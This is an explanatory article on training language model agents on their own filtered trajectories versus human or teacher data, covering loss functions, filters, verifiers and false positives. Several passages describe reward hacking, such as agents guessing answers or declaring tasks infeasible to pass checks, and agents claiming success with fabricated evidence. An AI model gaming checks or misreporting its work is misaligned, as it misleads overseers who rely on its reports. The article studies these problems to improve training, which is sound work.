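# Training language model agents on their own filtered outputs, compared with supervised data, for long tasks

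## Agents, trajectories and where their training data comes from

A language model agent is a language model that acts over several steps in an environment such as a web browser, a terminal or a code repository. A program shows the model the current state of the environment, usually as text, runs the command the model writes in reply, and shows it the result. Developers improve agents partly by training them on records of earlier attempts at tasks, which can come from the agent itself, a stronger model or people. An agent's own attempts cost little to produce but include its mistakes, so developers usually discard the bad ones before training. Records that people made or checked are more reliable, but they cost more as tasks get longer.

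### One task in a browser

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests web agents on 812 tasks using a map and working imitations of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system. One task, used as an example in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024), is to find the minimum travel time by car from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) to the University of Pittsburgh. The agent receives each page as a list of elements with identification numbers and responds with commands such as `click [id]`, `type [id] [text]` and `stop [answer]`. The table shows one possible attempt. Its first page comes from a sample in *WebArena*; the later pages, their element numbers and the travel time are illustrative.

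| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Map home page: search box (164), button "Go" (171), link "Find directions between two points" (174) | Click 174 |
| 2 | Directions form: empty boxes "From" (201) and "To" (203) | Type "Carnegie Mellon University" into 201 |
| 3 | "From" now has text, "To" is still empty | Type "University of Pittsburgh" into 203 |
| 4 | Both boxes have text; the travel mode is "Foot"; button "Car" (207) | Click 207 |
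| 5 | The travel mode is "Car"; button "Go" (209) | Click 209 |
| 6 | A route with its distance, 1.4 km, and its time, 4 minutes | Stop with the answer "4 minutes" |

A trajectory is the full record of one such attempt, with its observations, reasoning and actions in order. The table leaves out the reasoning, which many agents write in a sentence or two before each action. For example, an agent might write that the page has a link for directions and that clicking it is the sensible next step. This pattern comes from *ReAct* (2022), a method that has language models alternate between reasoning and acting.

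A long-horizon task takes tens or hundreds of dependent steps, often with feedback only at the end. Even in the short map task, if the agent types the wrong university in step 2, every later page is wrong and no error message appears. A program checks the answer against a reference only after the last action.

Zhou and colleagues call their tasks long-horizon, although they cap attempts at 30 steps and the graduate students who tried a sample took 110 seconds on average. The term has since been applied to much longer tasks. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) train a coding agent that works for more than ten hours and makes over 1,000 tool calls on its hardest tasks. Findings from tasks of one length may not hold for tasks of the other.

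### What training does with a trajectory

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Patel and colleagues cut trajectories into single steps for this purpose. The input of each example is the objective $i$, the current observation $o_t$ and the previous action $a_{t-1}$, and the target is the action $a_t$ that the agent took. The attempt in the table would yield six examples. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

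$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(a_t \mid i, o_t, a_{t-1})\right]$$

which is the average, over all the examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. Suppose the model gives "click 174" a probability of 0.2 in step 1. The loss on that example is about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the alternatives become less likely. Fine-tuning, in short, makes the recorded actions more probable in situations like the recorded ones.

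The formula doesn't measure whether an action was right, so training reinforces a click from a failed attempt as much as a click from a successful one. Right actions therefore have to be separated from wrong ones when the examples are chosen.

### Who acted, and who chose

That choice involves two separate questions, which descriptions of training methods often run together.

Training trajectories differ in who produced the actions. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produced by doing the task. Mind2Web, for example, contains demonstrations of 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Teacher data consists of trajectories from a different, usually stronger, model. *SynthAgent* (2025), for example, includes web agents fine-tuned on trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Self-training updates a model's weights on trajectories that the same model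 produced.

Training data also differs in who decided what to keep. A filter is the rule that selects trajectories, or steps within them, for training. An unsupervised filter relies on signals such as error messages or the model's own statements that it failed, without using correct answers, tests or human verdicts. Patel and colleagues used one that dropped an attempt if the website returned an error or if the model wrote that the task was impossible. A supervised filter uses human verdicts or material that people made, such as answer keys, tests or reference solutions. It can still run automatically. A program can check the map answer instantly, but only because someone worked out the correct travel time beforehand. For *WebArena*, two annotators wrote a reference answer to each such question and a third settled disagreements.

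A verifier is anything that judges an attempt, such as a test suite, a check on the final state of a website, another model or a person. Filtered self-training means training a model only on those of its own trajectories that pass the filter. Researchers also call it rejection sampling fine-tuning or filtered behaviour cloning. A round is one cycle of generating trajectories, filtering them and training on the ones that remain.

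Filters make mistakes. If the agent in the example had answered "1.4 km", it would not have triggered an error message or admitted failure, so an unsupervised filter would have kept the attempt. A failed or improper trajectory that the filter keeps is a false positive. Precision is the share of kept trajectories that succeeded, and it was about 43% for Patel and colleagues' filter.

An answer key would have caught the confusion of distance with time, but an agent that guessed "4 minutes" without opening the directions form would still pass. An agent that answers "N/A" to everything would also pass the tasks that Zhou and colleagues deliberately made impossible. Passing a check without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and training on such passes teaches the agent to take the shortcut.

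### From board games to agents

Researchers trained systems on improved versions of their own play before language model agents existed. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. A neural network can propose a move immediately, while a tree search takes longer but finds better moves by simulating thousands of continuations. They trained the network to imitate the search, used the improved network to guide the next search, and repeated the cycle. Their final program, which started with no knowledge of good play, beat the champion program MoHex 1.0.

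Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (*STaR*, 2022) credit expert iteration as an inspiration, but they used known correct answers instead of search. They had a language model write out its reasoning on each question, kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process.

They ran into a limit that every later version shares. A problem that the model never solves contributes no training examples, so progress stops once the model solves no new ones. They addressed this by showing the model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. With this step added, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned to give answers directly, scored 73.0%. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried the same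 step in preliminary experiments and got many more false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) then applied a looser filter to machine translation, where no single answer is correct. Its "Grow" step samples many translations of each sentence, and its "Improve" step fine-tunes the model on those that score above a threshold. Because sampling takes the most compute, the method reuses each batch for several Improve steps and raises the threshold each time. The scores come from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, so the filter counts as supervised even though nobody inspects the individual translations.

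Singh and colleagues scored solutions only as right or wrong and applied the loop to competition mathematics and programming. On these tasks, training on the model's own correct solutions worked better than training on solutions written by people. Each solution was still a single response, and the model had no environment to act in.

In the same month, December 2023, *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to an agent that answers questions by alternating reasoning with look-ups of outside information. A year earlier, *ReAct* had tried fine-tuning and concluded that further progress would need more high-quality human annotations. *ReST meets ReAct* mostly used trajectories from its own agent instead. In 2024, Patel and colleagues applied self-training to web-browsing agents. To obtain better samples, *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added a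 second model that reflects on the agent's attempts.

Fine-tuning on filtered trajectories is now a normal stage in building agents. Zhang and colleagues place it after the creation of practice tasks and before reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps acting and learns from the rewards it receives.

### The combinations, and the word "self-improvement"

The answers to the two questions can be combined in nine ways. Some of the examples below come from translation or question answering, because researchers tried several of these combinations there first.

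| Who produced the actions | Nobody filtered | Unsupervised filter | Supervised filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Gulcehre and colleagues: one run on every sampled translation, together with the human originals | Patel and colleagues: browser attempts without errors or admissions of failure | Zelikman and colleagues: reasoning that ends in the answer from the key |
| A stronger model | Aksitov and colleagues: an unfiltered mixture for their smallest model | Aksitov and colleagues: a large model's trajectories, ranked by a language model, for smaller models | Zhang and colleagues: trajectories from the model Kimi K3 that pass every unit test |
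| A person | Gulcehre and colleagues: the baseline, on all the human translations | A possible case: demonstrations, minus those in which the website returned an error | Gulcehre and colleagues: human translations that score above the reward model's threshold |

The term "self-improvement" is used for more than one of these cells. Patel and colleagues use it for a model that learns from its own attempts with no human labels. Aksitov and colleagues use it in their subtitle, and their experiments include a large model learning from its own trajectories, small models learning from the large one, ranking by a language model, and filtering by people.

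Surveys differ on what counts as self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires a repeating loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and it expressly allows teacher models and outside verifiers in that loop. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires updates to depend on the agent's own experience. It excludes standard distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs regardless of what the student has done. A loop that repeatedly trains an agent on fresh teacher data could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

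The term "rejection sampling fine-tuning" is no more reliable. Zhang and colleagues use it for a stage in which all the trajectories come from Kimi K3. A gain reported under either name is hard to interpret without knowing which model generated the trajectories and who or what selected them.

### Price, quality and the risk of learning mistakes

Self-training is clearly cheaper than using supervised data, because once the tasks and the environment exist, another attempt requires little more than computing time. Yang and colleagues note that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and Dou and colleagues add that trajectories from stronger models can also be costly and sometimes impractical to get.

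A supervised filter is an intermediate case, in which people write one answer or one set of tests per task instead of performing every step. The same answer or tests can then check any number of attempts. Sometimes the human work already exists. For example, Zhang and colleagues took their tests from public code repositories, where programmers had written them to check new features.

Human demonstrations are of higher quality, but they also need checking. Zhou and colleagues report that five computer science students completed only 78% of the *WebArena* tasks they tried. Half of their failures came from misread questions, such as giving a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time, incomplete answers or unfinished work. A more distinctive advantage of demonstrations is that a person or a stronger model can show the agent how to do something it has never managed, which by definition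 is missing from its own successes.

Self-training is risky because minimizing the loss makes whatever outputs were kept more probable, so it can strengthen wrong actions and biases along with skills. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that human or supervised filtering may reduce the risk, but they studied the unsupervised version because datasets for such complex tasks are difficult and expensive to produce. *Re-ReST* also warns about amplified biases, although its method relies on correct feedback during training. In the map example, an agent that tends to report the distance would generate many attempts ending in "1.4 km". An unsupervised filter would pass them, and training would make the agent give that kind of answer more often.

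## How training on filtered outputs changes a model

Training increases how often the agent gives an answer that passes the filter. The size of the increase depends on how often the agent gave that answer before training and on what else the filter removes. Both effects can be calculated from how a single round of filtering and training works.

### One round, step by step

In each round, the model attempts every task $k$ times, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. The full loop runs as follows, with $f$ standing for the filter:

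```
model = base
for each round:
    kept = []
    for each task x:
        sample k trajectories from model on x
        passed = the trajectories with f(x, trajectory) = 1
        add at most c of passed to kept
    model = fine_tune(base, kept)
```

Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most $c = 10$ solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the dataset. They restarted from the base model in every round. Continuing from the latest model gave similar results on the programming benchmark they trained for, but restarting worked substantially better on a different one.

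Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserAgent*, ran one such round for a web agent that answers questions by browsing Wikipedia. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,300 trajectories by GPT-4.1. The model then attempted each training question four times, and a program compared its answers with the reference answers. The researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts, and from each they took the right attempt with the most reasoning steps. They also mixed in some of the GPT-4.1 data so that the model would not forget the answer format. Choosing the attempts with the most steps will tend to make the agent take more steps, whether or not they help.

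The loss resembles the one in the previous section, but it adds up the steps of each kept trajectory and takes the agent's full history as input:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(x,\tau)\in K}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $K$ is the set of kept trajectories and $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done before action $a_t$. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web agents, uses a loss of this form. The sum covers only the agent's own actions. The trajectory also includes the pages a website returns, but their probabilities do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. A whole trajectory $\tau$ can therefore be treated as one output with probability $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$.

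### Why unfiltered outputs teach nothing on average

Suppose the developer skips the filter and trains on every attempt. Fine-tuning then follows the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$, averaged over trajectories that $\pi_\theta$ itself generated. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity, so the probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\right]=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

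For example, suppose a model clicks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a single adjustable number, the log-odds of A, controls the choice. Each A in the training data raises that number by 0.3, and each B lowers it by 0.7. Since A appears 70% of the time, the increases and decreases cancel.

Even if the average change is zero, chance can still shift the model. Ten samples might include nine As, and training would then move the model towards A for no good reason.

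The cancellation also requires sampling at exactly the model's own probabilities, but developers often sample differently. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a temperature below 1 makes likely outputs more likely. At $T = 0.5$ the 70/30 split becomes 84/16, and training on those samples moves the model towards 84/16. A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and truncation removes the least likely tokens from the choices at each step. Singh and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens, so some of the change in their model presumably came from these settings rather than the filter.

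This effect can be large. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained on the rest without checking whether the solutions worked. This raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the original model's temperature raised its score to no more than 43.5%. In a stress test, they sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, and the model trained on those outputs still reached 48.1%, although about 62% of them contained no usable code.

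They explain the gain by splitting the loss at each token into parts:

$$L(\theta)=-\log M_\theta+(1-T)\,H_\theta+T\cdot\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta,T})+\text{constant}$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the tokens kept after truncation, $H_\theta$ measures how evenly it spreads probability among them, and the KL term measures how far it has moved from the original model on those tokens. With $T=1$ and no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third is lowest at the original model, consistent with the zero gradient above. Truncation adds the first term, which moves probability away from unlikely tokens. A temperature above 1 makes the second term reward an even spread among the kept tokens. The trained model therefore makes fewer errors where only one token fits, while still giving probability to several tokens where several approaches would work.

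These were single answers to programming problems, not long trajectories, but the result matters for any experiment on filtered self-training. Showing that the filter helped requires comparing the trained model with one trained on unfiltered samples drawn with the same settings, not just with the untrained model.

### How a filter shifts the probabilities

Let $f(x,\tau)$ be 1 if the filter keeps a trajectory and 0 if it drops it. The kept trajectories then follow the distribution

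$$q(\tau\mid x)=\frac{\pi(\tau\mid x)\,f(x,\tau)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_\tau\pi(\tau\mid x)\,f(x,\tau)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the share of attempts that pass. Fine-tuning moves the model towards $q$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the equivalent description for general rewards: the loss is the cross-entropy between the model and its own data reweighted by reward.

Dividing by $Z(x)$ scales up the probability of every kept trajectory by the same factor. The table shows the result for the map task from the previous section, using invented starting probabilities and assuming that training reproduces $q$ exactly.

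| Attempt | Before training | After, with an unsupervised filter | After, with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the route page and answers "4 minutes" | 30% | 35% | 86% |
| Guesses "4 minutes" without opening the form | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| Answers "1.4 km" | 50% | 59% | 0% |
| Ends in an error message | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The wrong answer "1.4 km" gains nine points under the unsupervised filter only because the filter removed other attempts. Proper answers outnumber guesses six to one in every column because a pass-or-fail filter gives equal weight to every attempt it keeps. Filtering with the answer key therefore still makes guesses almost three times as common.

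### The link to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase its expected reward. If the reward is $f$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[f(x,\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[f(x,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\right]$$

The first step of fine-tuning on kept trajectories is the same, apart from a scaling factor, as a step of REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that Williams published in 1992, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. In both, passing attempts contribute their gradient and failing ones contribute nothing. The match is exact only while the samples come from the current model. Standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, whereas filtered self-training takes many steps on one batch. Singh and colleagues point out that this makes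 filtered self-training easier to use with very large models.

How a developer averages the data also affects which tasks influence training most. REINFORCE weights every kept trajectory equally, so tasks that the agent usually solves supply most of the gradient. Averaging within each task first gives hard tasks more influence. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this version approximately maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate. Differentiating their formula shows that this version multiplies the REINFORCE gradient by $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$ for a task with pass rate $p$ and $k$ attempts. With 32 attempts, the multiplier is about 27 for a task with a 1% pass rate and 1.1 for one with a 90% pass rate. The cap of 10 solutions per problem has a milder effect in the same direction.

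It is unsettled whether the logarithm of the pass rate is a better target than the pass rate itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the logarithm as the direct counterpart of ordinary supervised training. Davis and Recht had argued earlier that this interpretation holds only when a question has a single correct output, and they see no reason to prefer the logarithm. Under either target, the optimum for a sufficiently flexible model is to put all its probability on correct answers.

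Singh and colleagues derive the loop in another way, from expectation-maximization, a general method for fitting models in which something is unobserved. For any distribution $q$ over trajectories,

$$\log\sum_\tau\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)f(x,\tau)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q[\log f(x,\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the pass rate. The expectation step sets $q$ to the tilted distribution from the table, which makes the two sides equal. Sampling and filtering produce draws from that distribution. The maximization step holds $q$ fixed and raises the right side by fine-tuning. Because the two sides were equal before fine-tuning, the left side cannot end up lower than it started.

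This explains why repeating the loop does not lower the average log pass rate on the training tasks, provided there are enough samples to represent $q$ accurately. The guarantee does not extend to new tasks, and the pass rate includes false positives.

### What failures add

Filtered fine-tuning discards failed attempts. Full reinforcement learning usually gives them negative weight, so training makes them less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward, then rescales the result. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and one attempt in four succeeds, the success gets a weight of 0.75 before rescaling and each failure gets −0.25.

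Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the constant multiplies a term that averages to zero. But it reduces noise, and it makes a bigger difference when training takes many steps on the same data. Negative weights on failures can then ruin the model, because training can lower the logarithm of a failure's probability without limit. Dropping failures removes this danger, but according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, it also keeps the model closer to the one that generated the data, which limits how much the model can improve before the developer has to sample again.

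*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem and fresh samples at every iteration. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on successes only | 52.3% |
| The same, with corrections for the model's movement since sampling and limits on updates | 56.1% |
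| REINFORCE, with −1 for failures | 53.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

The corrected success-only method learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its outputs then became less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Training on failures seems to help mainly by keeping the model from settling too early on a few ways of solving problems.

Training on some failed attempts hurt performance. Plain REINFORCE improved markedly when Xiong and colleagues removed problems on which every attempt had failed. Training on such problems makes everything the model tried less likely without showing it a better approach. GRPO ignores these problems automatically because each attempt's reward equals the average for that problem.

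*Agent Q* reported in 2024 that filtered fine-tuning tends to perform worse than standard reinforcement learning. The narrow gap in the table suggests that careful implementation keeps this disadvantage small, at least for problems solved in a single response. On long tasks, penalizing a failed trajectory also penalizes the correct steps in it, so failures are harder to use well.

### How many kept trajectories are right

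So far the calculations have used whatever the filter accepts. How much of that is correct depends on the agent as well as on the filter. If the agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, and the filter keeps a share $r$ of the successes and a share $e$ of the failures, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+(1-s)\,e}$$

Suppose 10% of attempts succeed and the filter keeps 80% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it keeps 80 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Only 47% of the kept attempts are successes, even though the filter classifies 89% of all attempts correctly. The other rows change one number at a time.

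| Attempts that succeed | Successes kept | Failures kept | Trajectories kept per 1,000 attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 107 | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 450 | 89% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 130 | 31% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 190 | 53% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 89 | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 350 | 23% |

Before filtering, the ratio of right to wrong attempts is $s/(1-s)$, and the filter multiplies it by $r/e$. In the first row, the ratio goes from 1:9 to 8:9. Keeping every success would raise it by only a quarter, whereas keeping 1% of failures instead of 10% would raise it tenfold. Hard tasks need a far more selective filter. To reach 90% precision, $r/e$ must be 81 when the agent succeeds 10% of the time and 891 when it succeeds 1% of the time.

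Training on data that is mostly wrong can still help. If the model reproduced the kept data exactly, its success rate would rise from 10% to 47%, and any filter that keeps successes at a higher rate than failures would raise it. But all the remaining failures would be of the kind the filter accepts, so a second round with the same filter would remove none of them. Such failures made up 9% of attempts before training and would make up 53% afterwards.

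### Tasks the agent never solves

Zelikman and colleagues were limited by the fact that unsolved problems contribute no examples. How many problems go unsolved depends partly on the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-s)^k$. For a task that it solves 1% of the time, that is about 4% with four attempts and 47% with 64. More sampling helps with rare successes, but not with tasks that the agent never solves. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the algorithm removes this limit.

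Impossible tasks harm training when the filter is imperfect, because every example they contribute is wrong. If the filter keeps 10% of failures, 64 attempts at such a task yield about six wrong examples.

Tasks that the agent always solves also add little. A perfect filter keeps every attempt at them, so the average gradient is again zero. This supports Yu and colleagues' decision to keep only questions with mixed results. Xiong and colleagues also removed problems with uniform results from REINFORCE training, and the simplified method matched GRPO, at 56.4%.

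### When checking is easier than doing

Filtering helps only if whatever does the checking can tell good attempts from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}=J(\text{model after reweighting by the verifier})-J(\text{model})$$

where $J$ is average performance, such as the success rate. In the first row of the precision table the gap is 37 percentage points, provided that the same rates hold on every task. The proviso matters because the reweighting takes place within each task. Imagine an easy task with 90% success and an equally common hard one with 10%. A filter that keeps 80% of all attempts at the easy task and 20% at the hard one, regardless of outcome, produces data with 74% precision, up from 50%. Its gap is zero, because it has not improved the mix of attempts at either task. High precision alone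 can therefore be misleading.

The definition allows any verifier, but Song and colleagues were mainly interested in models that check their own answers. They sampled 128 responses per question and had the same model judge each one. The results depended heavily on the task and the size of the model:

- On school and competition mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The smallest models had none under nearly every method of checking.
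- On factual questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point even for a model with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.
- On small sudoku puzzles, the same large model solved 9%, and filtering by its own verdicts raised that by 17 points. Smaller models in its family gained almost nothing, although checking a sudoku is much easier in theory than solving one.

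The sudoku result matters for agents because a model may check a task badly even when the task is easy to check in principle. A stronger verifier increased the gap, and a stronger generator reduced it because the generator's mistakes were harder to spot. When the researchers repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

Without outside information, training a model on its own outputs cannot give it knowledge it lacks. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that the model can still improve because some of its knowledge is hard to extract. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each of those answers has a 6% probability. The other 40% of the time it starts with B and always continues the same way, so that answer has a 40% probability. Choosing the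 likeliest token at each step leads to one of the 6% answers, because A is the likelier start. Training can make the better-rated answer easy to produce, which they call sharpening.

The researchers sampled 50 answers per question, kept the one the model gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on it. Compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, this improved the accuracy of a small model, Phi3.5-Mini, by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics but by only 2% on school mathematics. Selecting by probability alone sometimes favoured short answers that skipped useful reasoning. An agent trained this way might learn to stop early.

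Sharpening also requires the good answer to appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the target answer. That probability can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer, so the limit is especially relevant to long tasks. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this dependence under additional assumptions about the model.

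Later work supports the idea that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that even reinforcement learning with correct answers mostly re-ranks tokens the base model already favoured, at a small number of points where the model is uncertain. A method that trained only at those points, on the base model's own attempts, used much less compute and matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on mathematics.

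The experiment with unchecked programming solutions fits this explanation less well. After training, the share of hard problems that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, a bigger gain in percentage points than the rise from 18.3% to 33.6% on single attempts. Extra attempts would have become less useful if training had simply concentrated probability on one answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also attribute the improvement to latent ability, but they argue that training preserved variety where it was useful.

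Filtering with an answer key or a test suite partly avoids this limit, because the results contain information that the model did not have. However, a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

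## Who decides what counts as success: tests, model judges and people

How reliable a pass-or-fail result is depends on the verifier that produced it. When a verifier accepts a failed trajectory (a false positive), it adds a bad example to the training data. When it rejects a successful one (a false negative), it discards a good example and can bias the data towards the styles of solution it accepts.

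### Error messages and admissions of failure

The verifiers that need the fewest resources use only signals already in the trajectory. Patel and colleagues' filter, which had 43% precision, was one of these. Such a filter can work only if failed attempts show these signals more often than successful ones do.

Error signals may not distinguish failed runs from successful ones on long terminal tasks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, of which 610 succeeded. Error signals appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones, because running into errors and fixing them is a normal part of the work. A filter that dropped every run with an error signal would keep 26% of the successes and 28% of the failures. About 32% of the remaining runs would be successes, compared with 34% without the filter.

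The agent's own account of the outcome is only a little more useful. In 18% of the failed runs, the agent stopped or declared failure soon after recovery became impossible. Dropping only those runs would raise precision to about 39%. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, and the fabrication usually started at or after the point where recovery became impossible. A filter that relies on the final report would keep these runs.

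### State checks

A state check is a program that inspects the environment after the agent's last action. This is useful on a desktop, where much of what decides success, such as a file's contents or a hidden setting, never appears in a screenshot. For *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote inspection programs for 33 desktop applications. The programs read saved files, settings databases and the browser's debugging interface, and tasks have about seven checks on average. The researchers ran an agent on practice tasks and fixed the programs where they gave wrong verdicts. The finished checks agreed with human verdicts more closely than a model judge did, especially where success depended on fine details of an application's state.

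A state check misses anything its author did not think to inspect, including the agent's route and any damage elsewhere. It can also be too strict. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks and compared the labels with the results of the benchmarks' own checking programs. When the programs passed a trajectory, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the programs passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts judged successful. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave it in a full sentence.

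*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar pattern on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. A manual audit of every passing trajectory found no false positives, but two annotators identified 37 and 35 successes among the rejected ones. In one of these, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of allowed names.

Checks that a model writes for each new task take less work to produce but pass more failed attempts. In *SCALECUA* (2026), such checks agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 trajectories. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that generated checks passed 17% of failures on phone tasks and 26% on desktop tasks, about as many as a model judge did. Its own verifier explores the application before writing checks and can return no verdict. On the phone tasks, it gave a verdict in 82% of cases and passed 8% of failures. This option suits filtering because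 a developer can discard the undecided attempts and sample more.

An agent can pass a state check without doing the work if the required state already holds at the start, or if the correct response is to refuse. Of the 100 tasks that *AgentRewardBench* took from WorkArena++, a benchmark of office workflows, 21 are classed as infeasible. Suppose the check only requires the agent to say that the task is infeasible. An agent that solves 20% of the feasible tasks and declares 30% of all tasks infeasible at random would pass about 16 feasible tasks and 6 infeasible ones. More than a quarter of the kept trajectories would then show an agent declaring a task infeasible without investigating it. Developers can find tasks whose required state already holds by running each check on the untouched environment. For infeasible tasks, the check needs to confirm that the agent found the actual obstacle.

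### Unit tests on code

Most training tasks for coding agents come from public repositories. The agent reads a bug report and edits the code, and its patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. Before including a task, developers confirm that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the original fix. This ensures that an agent can't pass by leaving the code unchanged, but incorrect patches may still pass.

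In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 coding tasks, and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%). In one task, the fix had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

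*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 7.8% and 12.75%. The studies used different patches and methods, so the higher figure may reflect a more thorough search rather than worse patches. Stronger tests can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* found that its first version included tests tied to details of the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and it revised or removed those tests before counting rejections.

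Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited a training set, SWE-Gym. They collected 1,854 distinct patches that a 9-billion-parameter model wrote and that passed the tests, then had Claude and GPT models judge each one. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both model families judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour. They found that 26.1% were false positives, 36.6% were judged correct by both families, and the remaining 37.3% were undetermined. If these verdicts are right, between 37% and 74% of the patches that passed the tests were correct, depending on how many of the undetermined ones were. But the verdicts are imperfect. When two of the researchers labelled 15 of the false positives blind, one judged 10 of them wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

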